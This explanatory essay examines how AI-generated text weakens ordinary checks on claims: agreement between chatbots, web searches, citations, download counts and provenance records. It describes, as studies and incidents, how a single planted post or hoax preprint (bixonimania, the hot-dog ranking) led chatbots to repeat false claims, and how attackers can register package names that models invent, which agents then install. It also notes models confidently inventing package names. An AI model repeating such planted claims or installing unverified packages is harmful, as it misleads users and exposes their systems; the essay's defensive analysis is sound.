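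A panel can therefore improve accuracy by correcting mistakes that its members make separately, which were common in Liu's contest, but it leaves the mistakes they all make. A panel can also do worse than its best member. When Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models of unequal quality, majority voting on a hard question set scored 10 points lower on average than the trio's best model.

### What a user may infer

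Suppose a chatbot gives 12 March as the local historian's birthday. The user then asks another company's model for the birthday without mentioning the first answer. If the second model also gives 12 March, and the two models are like the sources in the earlier example, whose wrong dates matched one time in five, the shared answer is 77% likely to be right.

If she instead asks the second model whether the historian was born on 12 March, a yes may be much weaker evidence. Suppose the model says yes to 95% of correct dates and 55% of incorrect ones. Its yes would raise the probability that the date is correct only from 45% to 59%. She could ask a different model to look for errors in a long answer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of the problems they found, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%.

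Agreement among models deserves less weight when the question has a popular wrong answer, when the standard method doesn't fit the case, or when there are few possible answers. For example, three chatbots are more likely to agree by chance on the season a treaty was signed than on the exact day, because there are only four seasons but 365 days to choose from.

Disagreement is easier to interpret, because two different birthdays can't both be right. Suppose each model is right 45% of the time, they err independently, and when both are wrong, their dates match one time in five. If they give different dates, the chance that each date is right falls from 45% to about 34%, and there is about a one in three chance that neither is right. Asking a third model to break the tie would again raise the question of which errors it shares with the other two.

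A weaker model's disagreement gives a reader less reason to doubt a claim. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades others, it overrates models less accurate than itself because it accepts mistakes that match its own, and underrates more accurate ones because it marks their right answers wrong on questions it gets wrong itself. Suppose the first model is right 95% of the time on a type of question and the second only 60%, with independent errors. If they disagree, the first is still about 90% likely to be right.

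A lack of disagreement between models doesn't show that a claim is true either. With Gorbett and colleagues' probes, the second model rejected only about two in five of the false claims that the better model had accepted.

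## Looking a claim up on a web that contains generated text

A user who still doubts a date after two chatbots agree on it will probably search the web. A page that gave the same date used to be some evidence for it, because the author had usually got the date from a book, a record or another person. Now the author may have got it from a chatbot and may not say so.

### How a claim returns as its own confirmation

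Suppose a chatbot makes up a birthday for the local historian who wrote the pamphlet on Tordesillas. The date could spread like this:

1. A blogger asks the chatbot about her, and it answers that she was born on 12 March.
2. The blogger puts the date in a post about local writers.
3. A search engine ranks the post first for her name, because hardly any other page mentions her.
4. A second chatbot searches the web, finds the post and repeats the date with a link. A student also finds the post and cites it in an essay, which goes online.
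5. The user, who got 12 March from the first chatbot, looks it up. She finds the post, the essay and the second chatbot's answer, and counts three confirmations.

Nobody has consulted a birth register. Even if the historian had been born in June, the user would have found the same three confirmations. Developers may later train new models on the post and the essay, and those models could give 12 March without searching.

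Generated text on the web is most likely to seem to confirm a model's false claim when the fact is obscure, because few other pages contradict it. A wrong year for the Treaty of Tordesillas, by contrast, would have to outrank the many pages that give 1494. Models also make up obscure facts most often, so a web search is least reliable for the claims that most need checking.

Journalists call it circular reporting when several reports seem independent but all go back to one source. The problem is much older than chatbots. *The Invention Of The Brazilian Aardvark* (Walsh, 2014), drawing on an article by Eric Randall, describes a well-known case from Wikipedia. In July 2008, Dylan Breves edited the entry on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that people also call it "a Brazilian aardvark". He had invented the name and cited no source. About a year later he found the phrase on hundreds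 of other websites, and the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail* have since printed it. When a coati escaped in Buckinghamshire in 2013, a local newspaper's headline, quoted in Wiktionary's *Brazilian aardvark*, announced a "Brazilian aardvark on the loose in Marlow".

By then, anyone who doubted the nickname could have found newspapers that supported it. The repetition even made the claim true, because an animal's nickname is whatever people call it, but repeating a birthday wouldn't change when someone was born.

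### The invention of bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in chatbots' answers. She explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she made up an eye condition, bixonimania, and left mentions of it where companies collect training data. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) in early 2024.

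One of the preprints, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a trial in which blue light turned people's eyelids pink. Its participants are "fifty made-up individuals", some with skin types Q and Z, and it thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". The wavelengths it gives for blue light are those of green to red light. Three of its nine references have bixonimania in their titles, so they must be invented too.

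In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. One of the two preprints on the condition did not go online until 6 May, so the chatbots must have picked it up from the blog posts or the other preprint. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, a chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned that she spent a lot of time in front of a screen.

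That November, the disease appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, examined 250 patients in India with dark skin around the eyes. They found that patients with more severe darkening spent more time looking at screens. They also wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cited the preprint. The article had real measurements of screen time, independent of the hoax, but no evidence of its own about the invented disease. A reader who took it as a second source for bixonimania would have counted the preprint twice.

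Osmanovic Thunström thinks the journal's mention made chatbots treat the disease as more real. That is plausible, but she described no comparison that would separate the effect of the mention from that of the blog posts and preprints. The journal has since retracted the article, acknowledging "one reference to a fictitious disease" in its notice, as quoted by Futurism. The publisher of the preprint posted under the names Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024) withdrew it on 10 April 2026, nearly two years after posting it.

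Someone who looks up bixonimania today will learn that it is fake, because its inventor said so. When a chatbot makes up a disease by accident, there is no one to disclose it, because no one knows the disease was invented.

### The hot-dog champion

In early 2026, Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, got AI systems to repeat a false claim by publishing a single post on his own website. The post ranked technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs, based on a South Dakota championship that never took place, and put him first. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he said that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. According to Futurism, Gemini and the AI summaries above Google's search results repeated it, but Claude did not.

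Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody had searched for the subject before, so one page could easily dominate the results. Almost nobody had searched for the historian's birthday either, so one page could easily dominate there too. During the interview, the host searched for the best traffic police at hula-hooping, another of Germain's inventions, and Google's summary described a sergeant in Portland who directs traffic with hoops.

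Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take Germain's title by publishing a page about a later contest in Paris. Germain says the chatbot still named him as champion. He suspects that his BBC article helped, because it repeated the claim while saying it was false, and that a few blogs repeating the claim helped too. If he is right, debunking a claim can make it easier to find. A user who only counts the pages that mention a claim may be counting some that deny it.

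Germain was joking, but he also found companies using the same trick to promote medical products and financial services. He still expects chatbots to do well on questions such as what Plato's main ideas were, because many sources agree about them.

### Why accuracy can hold while evidence disappears

*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested how search results change as generated pages accumulate. The researchers took 1,000 questions with known answers and used Google to collect ten web pages for each. GPT-5-nano, a small model, then acted as a specialist in getting pages to rank well and wrote 20 more pages per question, each based on a random selection of the original ten. The researchers added the generated pages one at a time until two thirds of the pool was generated.

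At each stage, they picked the ten best pages in two ways. One used BM25, a standard formula that scores pages by the words they share with the question. The other used a language model to judge which pages were relevant. A model then answered the question from the ten pages.

| Generated pages in the pool | In the top ten (BM25) | In the top ten (model) | Correct answers (BM25) | Correct answers (model) |
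|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

Generated pages took up more than their share of the top ten results, but the answers stayed about as accurate as before because the generated pages repeated what the original ones contained. They were also more likely than the originals to contain the right answer (67% versus 52%), perhaps because each combined several originals.

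The results could no longer reveal a mistake. Suppose three researched pages answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A chatbot that relies on the top page will be right 80% of the time. A user who reads all three can do better, because when they all agree, they are right more than 98% of the time. Now suppose generated copies of the top page replace the other two. The chatbot is still right 80% of the time, so a test of its accuracy would show no change. But the three pages now always agree, and they are right only 80% of the time. Three matching pages would have been enough evidence for the user with the stone monument, who needs 98%, before the copies replaced the other pages, but not afterward.

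Yu and colleagues also tested pages that a model had written as clickbait and then altered to include plausible false details. These pages made up as much as 24% of the top ten results with BM25, but the ranking model kept almost all of them out. The answering model also rarely cited them, so accuracy with BM25 fell only from 68.2% to 65.6%. These results are somewhat reassuring about deliberate pollution, although the models may have been reacting to the clickbait style more than to the false details. A well-written page that repeats an unintentional error might still be retrieved and cited.

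### How many cited sources are generated

The researchers chose how many generated pages to put in their pool, so their experiment can't show how many a user is likely to come across. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, measured this for ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with web search on. They asked each tool 712 questions in English about politics, health and the environment, mostly taken from questions people had put to AI search tools. The answers cited 26,266 different sources, and Allaham and Diakopoulos could extract the text of 19,154.

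Pangram, a program trained to tell generated writing from human writing, classed the text of about 16% of the sources as generated or likely to be. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Of the three topics, health had the highest share and politics the lowest. Most of the flagged pages were on sites that the four tools seldom cited, but some were on Reddit, in a US government archive of medical papers and on the sites of Indian newspapers.

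Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts from before 2022 or on 200 texts the researchers generated with current models. A detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human writing would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of 200 human texts, so false alarms probably explain little of the 16%. Misses are a bigger concern, because Pangram missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had exposed as publishing generated news. If it missed generated text among the cited sources at the same rate, the real share would be about 23%. But nobody has confirmed that all 105 articles were generated, so people may have written some of the ones it appeared to miss.

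The 16% is the share of sources that were generated, and the audit did not measure how many of those were wrong. It is also a poor estimate of the chance that a page echoes the claim a user is checking, which greatly weakened the second source in the schoolteacher example. A person can copy a chatbot's claim into their own article, and Pangram would class the article as human-written. A model can also summarise a document that the user has never seen, so a generated page may draw on a separate source.

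### Citation monoculture

Different chatbots may lead a user to the same few sources, even when every source is real. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, call this citation monoculture. They collected 120 papers on distillation and showed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a random 30 at a time. Each model had to write a short review or position piece citing at most ten. The researchers kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts, so the models couldn't simply pick famous work.

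For each of the eleven models tested, the 12 most-cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations, compared with the 15.6% expected if the model chose at random. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although each paper was an option about 30 times. The models largely favoured the same papers, and models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same one. Even the best mixture of the eleven models kept 55% of the concentration above chance.

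Perhaps the models favoured certain papers because they were the most useful. To test this, the researchers gave 53 of the same tasks to eight experts, whose choices were about as evenly spread as random ones. But one expert did most of the tasks, and the study covers a single subject. When the researchers removed the limit of ten, the models cited most of the papers and showed no clear favourites.

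If two chatbots cite the same article for a claim, the user still has only one source. Their agreement doesn't show that the article is unusually good, because two models that select sources in the same way would often pick the same article even if it weren't. Asking a third company's chatbot for sources is therefore unlikely to broaden the user's evidence much.

The researchers also had eight of the models write new papers, which were added to the pool for the next round. After eleven rounds, the original 120 papers made up only 8% of the pool and received 15.6% of citations, down from a higher share earlier. The models therefore cited the originals at about twice their share of the pool, whereas the rankers in the retrieval experiment preferred generated pages. Whether generated text displaces its sources seems to depend on how a system chooses what to read and cite.

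### Fabricated references

A reference that appears to confirm a claim may name a work that does not exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for such references in 2.5 million scientific papers. They measured the share of references whose titles matched nothing in large databases, then subtracted the share that had gone unmatched before chatbots became common. By August 2025, the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on the biology preprint server bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN, an archive for the social sciences and law. They estimated that the four archives they studied would gain about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025. Most affected papers contained only a few fabricated references among real ones.

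More recent figures are higher. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports an audit that Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet*. The audit found a fabricated reference in about one biomedical paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE, a conference on computing education, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

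These references had all gotten past whatever checking the authors did. Models asked to supply references produce far more fabricated ones. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a 2026 benchmark of 13 models in which between 14% and 95% of references were fabricated, depending on the model.

Reviewers catch few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85% of the fabricated references were still there. Searching for the title may not expose a fabrication either, because Google Scholar creates an entry for a work once other papers cite it, even if nobody ever wrote it. Zhao and colleagues' method accepted a title as genuine if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so it would have missed a frequently cited fabrication.

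A better test is to check the publication where the cited work should appear. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes how Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, couldn't find two recent articles that a colleague wanted. She opened the journal issues that should have contained them and found different articles.

A reference can also name a real work that does not support the claim. For example, a chatbot might cite the historian's own pamphlet, which never mentions her birthday, as the source for that date. Zhao and colleagues consider this more common than inventing a work and harder to detect, but they give no rate. Software can look up a title in seconds, but somebody has to read the work to find out what it supports.

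Finally, a reference may be real and support the claim but rest on generated text. Suppose a magazine profile gives the historian's birthday as 12 March because its writer asked a chatbot. A user who reads the profile will find the date there, and will discover the problem only if she asks where the magazine got it. Banchhor and colleagues' reference to the bixonimania preprint failed in much the same way, except that the false information came from a hoax rather than a chatbot.

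### Why a generated page can still be evidence

Some people would reply that this matters little if generated text is usually right. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the generated pages contained the right answer more often than the pages they came from. Allaham and Diakopoulos also accept that generated content isn't necessarily low quality.

The reply is correct about a single page. Suppose a model summarises a parish's baptism records and gives the historian's date of birth as 12 March. If she had been born in June, the records would have shown June, and so, very probably, would the summary. A user who had only a chatbot's guess now has good evidence, even though no person wrote the page, and might reasonably prefer that page to a careless human-written article.

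But a second summary of the same records would add little to the first. The reply also assumes that the model had records to summarise, and it may have had none for an obscure person's birthday. So the model's general accuracy gives her a reason to take a generated page seriously, but not to count ten such pages as ten independent reports.

### How to tell whether several pages have one origin

The simplest method is to follow each page's links and footnotes until they stop. If the essay cites the blog post and the post cites nothing, the user has only one, unsupported source. She can also search for an exact phrase and sort the results by date. For the claim that a coati is a Brazilian aardvark, this search would have led her to Wikipedia in July 2008. Dates shown on pages can be wrong, so a dated archive is a better guide.

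A shared mistake is stronger evidence of copying than a shared fact, since two independent writers would both spell the historian's village correctly anyway. Suppose both pages misspell it in the same way, and only one writer in 100 makes that mistake. Two independent writers would both make it about once in 10,000 times, but if one copied the other, both pages would contain it about once in 100 times. The shared misspelling therefore favours copying by 100 to 1. If the user had thought copying as likely as not, she should now be about 99% sure of it.

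Pages that took a claim from the same source may not share a mistake that reveals it, because a model can reword the claim in many ways. The user can then look for details that rewording alone wouldn't supply. If the claim is about a date of birth, an author who has seen the birth register might give the entry number, the parents' names or the reason an earlier book had the date wrong. A model can make up such details too, but the user can check an entry number against the register.

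### When a lookup does corroborate

A chatbot's claim can be wrong because the model has misreported what people have written, or because what they have written is wrong. An encyclopedia printed in 1990 can expose the first kind of mistake, because its text can't have been copied from a chatbot. If a chatbot dates the Treaty of Tordesillas to 1494 and the encyclopedia does too, the model did not make the year up. The encyclopedia may not expose a mistake that historians had already been repeating for a century, because the model probably learned from books that repeated it too, but a scan of the treaty could expose either kind of mistake.

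To check the date of a well-known treaty, the user may need only the encyclopedia, since scholars have had plenty of opportunity to correct it. She should be more careful with a subject that appears only on recent pages. A disease that doctors had been treating for years would appear in textbooks from before 2024. Bixonimania did not appear in them, but calling it "emerging" gave readers an excuse for its absence.

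The wording of the search also affects what she finds. If she searches for the historian's name together with "12 March", the search engine will favour pages that contain that date, including any derived from the chatbot's answer. A page with another date is more likely to appear if she searches for the name and "born" instead. If a page gives 3 June, it is unlikely to be derived from the chatbot's answer, so she has a reason to doubt that answer even if she can't tell who wrote the page.

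If every page she finds gives the birthday as 12 March and none gives a source, she has learned little about the actual date. One page that cites an entry in the local birth register is better evidence than all of them, provided that she or someone with no stake in the answer has looked at the entry.

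## Download counts, stars and other signs of popularity

A programmer who asks a chatbot for code is often told to install extra software. She can look the software up, check its download count, and see who recommends it. But anyone can add an entry to the lists that programmers consult, and some of the downloads may come from people who also learned of the software from a chatbot.

### What a download count records

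A package is a bundle of code that programmers can reuse, for instance to read spreadsheets or resize photographs. Programmers publish packages in public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a programmer types an install command with a package's name, her computer downloads whatever the registry holds under that name. Anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and neither reviews first uploads, according to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. A package can run code on her computer as soon as she installs it, so a language model can do more harm by making up a package name than by making up someone's birthday.

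*Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen and Sood, 2026) explains that, for each download, PyPI logs the package, its version, the time and the type of program that fetched it. The log doesn't show whether a person wanted the package. Many companies run build servers that may reinstall a program's packages every time someone changes its code. Mirrors copy whole registries to make downloads faster, scanners fetch packages to look for malware, and AI agents install packages while carrying out tasks. Shen and Sood excluded mirrors and other known bots, but the downloads they made with a script for an experiment still counted as human.

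A small download count may include no users at all. *SpellBound* (2020) cites an estimate by npm's creators that a package can get up to 50 downloads a day without any developer installing it, and about 94% of npm packages had fewer than that. A large count can also overstate use. *On the Diversity of Software Package Popularity Metrics* (2019) quotes a complaint that a big team may have to download a package again for each of its users. Still, *Deriving a Usage-Independent Software Quality Metric* (2020) found no closer measure than download counts of how much people use a package.

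### Why popularity is normally some evidence

Few programmers have time to read the code of every package they install, so they look at what others have chosen. If a package crashed whenever anyone ran it, most people who tried it would remove it, and some would warn others. So a package that many people keep using has had many chances to fail where they would notice. This holds even if they chose it only because it was popular, as long as they would have stopped using it if they had found a fault. They are like Goldman's second person, who would reject a borrowed claim if she found a good objection.

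How much a count adds depends on what the programmer wants to know.

| Claim about the package | What a high download count adds |
|---|---|
| It exists | Nothing beyond the registry entry itself |
| People use it | Some support, after allowing for automated downloads |
| It works | Support, if users would have noticed a fault and left |
| It is safe | Little, because malware can also do the job it advertises |

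Users notice a crash at once but may never notice that a package has copied their passwords. A package that was safe last month can also become dangerous overnight. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* describes an npm package with 671,000 downloads a month. On 28 August 2026, an attacker got ten malicious versions of it published under its real name. Almost all of those downloads were of earlier versions, so they were no evidence about the new ones. Kennedy's *Mini Shai-Hulud worm hits openapi-react-query-codegen* (2026) reports that the malware came with a valid signed record of its origin.

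### The huggingface-cli package

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, offered a tool called huggingface-cli. Programmers got it by installing a package called huggingface_hub. Language models often told them to install "huggingface-cli", although PyPI had no package of that name.

The security researcher Bar Lanyado came across the made-up package name huggingface-cli while testing four models with thousands of programming questions. His *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports fabrication rates from 22.2% for GPT-3.5 to 64.5% for Gemini, although he had told the models to say so if they didn't know an answer. He uploaded an empty package to PyPI under that name, and it got more than 30,000 downloads in three months. He then searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found that several large companies used or recommended the package. The instructions for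 one Alibaba research project included installing it.

A programmer who got the package name huggingface-cli from a chatbot in March 2024 and checked it would have found it on PyPI, but only because Lanyado had noticed the models' mistake and registered the name. The package had tens of thousands of downloads, but many probably came from people and programs following the same mistaken instruction. A large company recommended it, but the recommendation's author may have taken the name from a model. Lanyado doesn't trace how it got there, and a person could have made the same mistake unaided, since the real tool was called huggingface-cli. Either way, the recommendation can't have been based on the package working, because the package was empty.

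Some people who installed the empty package may never have noticed that it was empty. Anyone who already had huggingface_hub could install the package, type the tool's name and see the real tool run. The usual reason for trusting a popular package, that users would abandon a useless one, may therefore not apply here.

It isn't clear how many of the 30,000 downloads were automated. Lanyado calls them "authentic" and says he uploaded a second package, blabladsa123, to see how many downloads came from scanners. But he doesn't give its count, so readers can't subtract those downloads from the total. At the 50 downloads a day estimated for npm, mirrors and bots would account for about 4,500 in three months, or 15% of the total. The rest could be automated too. A single build server that reinstalled the package 100 times a day would add 9,000 downloads, and the comparison with blabladsa123 would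 miss them because the server would never have installed that package.

The total number of downloads is uncertain. The AI Incident Database's *Bar Lanyado* page puts it at more than 15,000, and the newsletter article *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* says the cause of the downloads is unclear. That total is too high for ordinary background traffic, so the made-up name evidently reached real programs or people, but the total doesn't show how many.

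### How often models make up package names

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models. Half of the requests came from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers took package names from install commands in the output. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and which would help with the original request. They counted a name as made up if it wasn't in the registry in January 2024.

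The models gave 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7% were made up. These included 205,474 distinct made-up names. On average, commercial models made up 5.2% of the names they gave, and open models made up 21.7%. The rate for GPT-4 was 4.05%, whereas Lanyado found 24.2%, so these rates depend heavily on the questions and the method of counting.

Spracklen and colleagues also took 500 requests that had produced a made-up package name and repeated each one ten times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Asking again would therefore have missed many of these errors. Recurring names are also the most useful to an attacker, who can register one and wait for a model to recommend it.

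*The Range Shrinks* gave the same requests to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models made up between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the package names they gave, similar to the rates for commercial models in 2024. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the others. There were 104 names that all five models made up, and just over half of these differed by a single character from a package in the registries. Small open models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them small, made up about 25% of the Python packages they named.

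Looking a name up in the registry still catches most of these errors. Of the 2,282 names that the five models made up, only 25 had an entry about six months later. But the check fails as soon as somebody registers the name, which is the first thing an attacker would do. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, call this "The Illusion of Verification" and add that an attacker can write convincing documentation and set up a GitHub repository for the package. At least 23 of the names that the 2026 models suggested had once belonged to malware that the registries removed.

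Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, got a very different figure. Their detector flagged 179 package names, mostly in code from a small Llama model, and half of them were already on PyPI. The figures differ partly because *The Range Shrinks* counted a name as made up only if it was missing from the registry when the model produced it, while Raj and Sahu also counted existing packages that looked suspicious, such as "pil", which a programmer might install when she wanted Pillow. Their detector relied mainly on how many people maintained a package and whether it linked to GitHub, so some of the packages it flagged may be harmless.

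### How react-codeshift reached 237 repositories

Nobody traced how the made-up name huggingface-cli spread, but Eriksen traced the spread of another, react-codeshift, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. That name seems to blend two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

On 17 October 2025, a developer added 47 generated "skills" to a public repository. A skill is a text file that tells an AI agent how to do a task. At least two of these contained instructions to download and run react-codeshift. Other developers copied the repository, usually by forking it (making a personal copy on GitHub). One user copied the file into more than 30 of his own repositories, and someone translated it into Japanese. By 14 January 2026, when Eriksen registered react-codeshift as an empty package, 237 repositories mentioned the name.

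A programmer who searched GitHub for the name in early January would have found more than 200 repositories that seemed to recommend it. They all traced back to the same commit (a saved set of changes), so they counted as one source, like Goldman's guru and his followers. Nobody who copied the instruction could have seen it work, because there was nothing to install. The number of repositories wasn't even evidence that the package existed.

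Eriksen's download figures show how much of a small count can be automated. The empty package got about 74 downloads on the first day and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3. Names he registers usually get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from mirrors and scanners, and then none. He attributes the later downloads to AI agents following the skills. That seems likely, although a few curious people could have produced the same numbers. If he is right, mirrors and scanners made about 86% of the downloads in those six days and agents made most of the rest, so the package may have had no human users.

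Checking a project's official documentation is safer than counting copies, but it can also fail. Eriksen's *npx Confusion* reports that the documentation for MikroORM, a database tool, included an instruction to run a package that nobody had published.

### Bought stars and faked downloads

Unlike the people in these two cases, some people deliberately make a package look popular. GitHub users can star a repository to bookmark it or show approval, and programmers often compare projects by their stars. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues, 2025) cites prices of €0.08 for a star from an account that GitHub will probably soon delete and €0.80 for one from a more convincing account. Downloads cost even less to fake, because anyone can write a script that fetches a package repeatedly.

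He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched GitHub's activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that had starred one repository and done almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that had starred the same repositories at about the same time. They found six million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories that seemed to have run a campaign to get them. At the peak, in July 2024, these repositories made up about one in six of those that gained at least 50 stars that month. The evidence is indirect, but about 90% of the suspected repositories had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample.

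Projects with those stars were rarely used. Of the 738 packages that He and colleagues found linked to the suspected repositories, about 70% had no other package depending on them. But people also fake dependence. Swierzy and colleagues identified 71,710 spam packages on npm, apparently created to exploit a scheme that paid developers according to how much other software relied on theirs. Of the 1,000 packages with the most direct dependents, 532 were spam. When the researchers also counted indirect dependents, meaning packages that depend on the dependents, none of the top 1,000 were spam.

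*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a Hugging Face page that imitated a real OpenAI release, Privacy Filter. The page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but told users to run a file that installed password-stealing software. In under 18 hours, it got about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes and reached first place on the site's trending list. HiddenLayer considers both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is better for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. HiddenLayer offers no comparable analysis of the downloads, but the count works out at nearly four a second for a page less than a day old.

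Faking popularity would help an attacker more if it also drew real users. Shen and Sood tested this with 622 new Python packages in 2023. They asked acquaintances to star the repositories of 100 of them, and bought 50 more stars for each of 25 of those. In a second experiment, they used a script to raise the typical package's download count from about 20 to 100. Three months later, neither group had detectably more downloads or other activity than the packages left alone. The experiments can't rule out an effect from something like 244,000 downloads, because the increases they tested were small. But the results are mildly reassuring for anyone who relies on counts, because if programmers mostly ignore small differences in popularity, a count is less likely to grow just because it was already high.

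Faked popularity often shows signs of manipulation, because one person has to imitate many, but there may be no such signs when real users follow a model's suggestion in good faith. Everyone who installed huggingface-cli could have had a genuine account and good intentions, in which case a perfect detector of fake accounts would not have changed the count. A programmer who has ruled out fraud still needs to ask why people installed the package.

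### When a count corroborates

A count is better evidence if most of it dates from before models could have recommended the package. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so if a package already had 200,000 downloads a week in 2019, they didn't come from chatbot advice. The date of the first upload is easy to check, and it would have been a warning about huggingface-cli, which was only a few months old. Swierzy and colleagues also consider a long history the hardest thing to fake. Good new packages have no such history, so a programmer needs other evidence for those.

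She can also look at which projects depend on the package, starting with ones she already trusts. If a well-known web framework uses the package's code, the framework will break when the package does, and its developers will have to fix the problem or find a replacement. A mention in a project's instructions is weaker evidence because it can stay there untested for months, as Alibaba's may have. Copies of one repository should count as a single project. Swierzy and colleagues also advise looking for mismatches, such as thousands of dependents but hardly any downloads.

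How strongly a high download count suggests that a package works depends on how often useless packages get counts as high. Suppose that 60% of working packages of a certain kind get at least 10,000 downloads a month. If only 2% of useless ones do, because people try them and stop using them, a count that high has a likelihood ratio of 30 and raises the probability that the package works from 50% to 97%. But if models keep recommending the useless ones and build servers keep reinstalling them, so that 40% reach 10,000, the ratio is only 1.5 and the probability rises to just 60%.

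The programmer won't know these percentages, but she can look for signs that users would have noticed a fault, such as bugs that people at different organisations reported and the package's developers then fixed. If she finds no such signs, she could run the package on an isolated computer to see whether it works, though it might do something she doesn't notice.

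## Records of where a claim or file came from

A provenance record gives part of the history of a file, such as a package in a registry or a web page that lists someone's birthday. It can show who published the file, when, and with what tool, and whether anyone has changed it since. It can't show that the contents are true, because a publisher can sign a file that contains mistakes.

Knowing a claim's origin still helps a user avoid counting one source several times. If five web pages call the local historian a schoolteacher, records may show that all five took the claim from one page. With the earlier example's figures, a user who counted the pages as five independent sources would be more than 98% confident in the claim, when she should be only 43% confident.

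### How a signed record works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for signed records of where a file came from. Camera makers, photo-editing programs and some AI companies use the standard. A local history society, for example, could attach such a record to a short biography of the historian that it publishes as a PDF.

1. The society's software writes statements about the file, such as when someone made it and with which program. C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls these statements assertions.
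2. The software calculates a hash of the file's contents, a short code that would almost certainly be different if anyone altered them, and adds it to the assertions.
3. It bundles the assertions into what the standard calls a claim, which here means the bundle and not a claim about the historian.
4. It signs the bundle with the society's private key, a secret number. A certificate from another organisation confirms that the key belongs to the society.
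5. The reader's software checks the record. The steps listed by C2PA include checking the signature, the time-stamp, whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, the assertions, the records of any earlier files used in this one, and the contents of the file.

If every check succeeds, the reader knows that someone with the society's key signed this exact file. If an impostor put the society's name on a different biography, a check would fail.

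Suppose the historian was born in June, but the biography gives her birthday as 12 March because its editor asked a chatbot. The signature is valid and nobody has altered the file, so the check succeeds. It would have succeeded whether the date was right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio for the date is 1. The check is still useful because the reader learns from it whose record of accuracy to consider and whom to ask about the date's source.

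### When the record is missing or the signer is careless

A record attached to a file is easily lost when someone takes a screenshot, converts the file, saves it again or pastes its text into an email. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, concludes that signed records are hard to forge but easy to remove. A missing record is therefore suspicious only if the reader had reason to expect one. If the society signs everything it publishes, an unsigned biography under its name is worth checking.

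A record can also be false if the signer is careless. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Adam Horshack generated an image of a pug flying an aeroplane and got a Nikon camera to sign it. He put the image into a file in Nikon's own format, then exploited a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode. Anyone who checked the result would have found a genuine Nikon signature.

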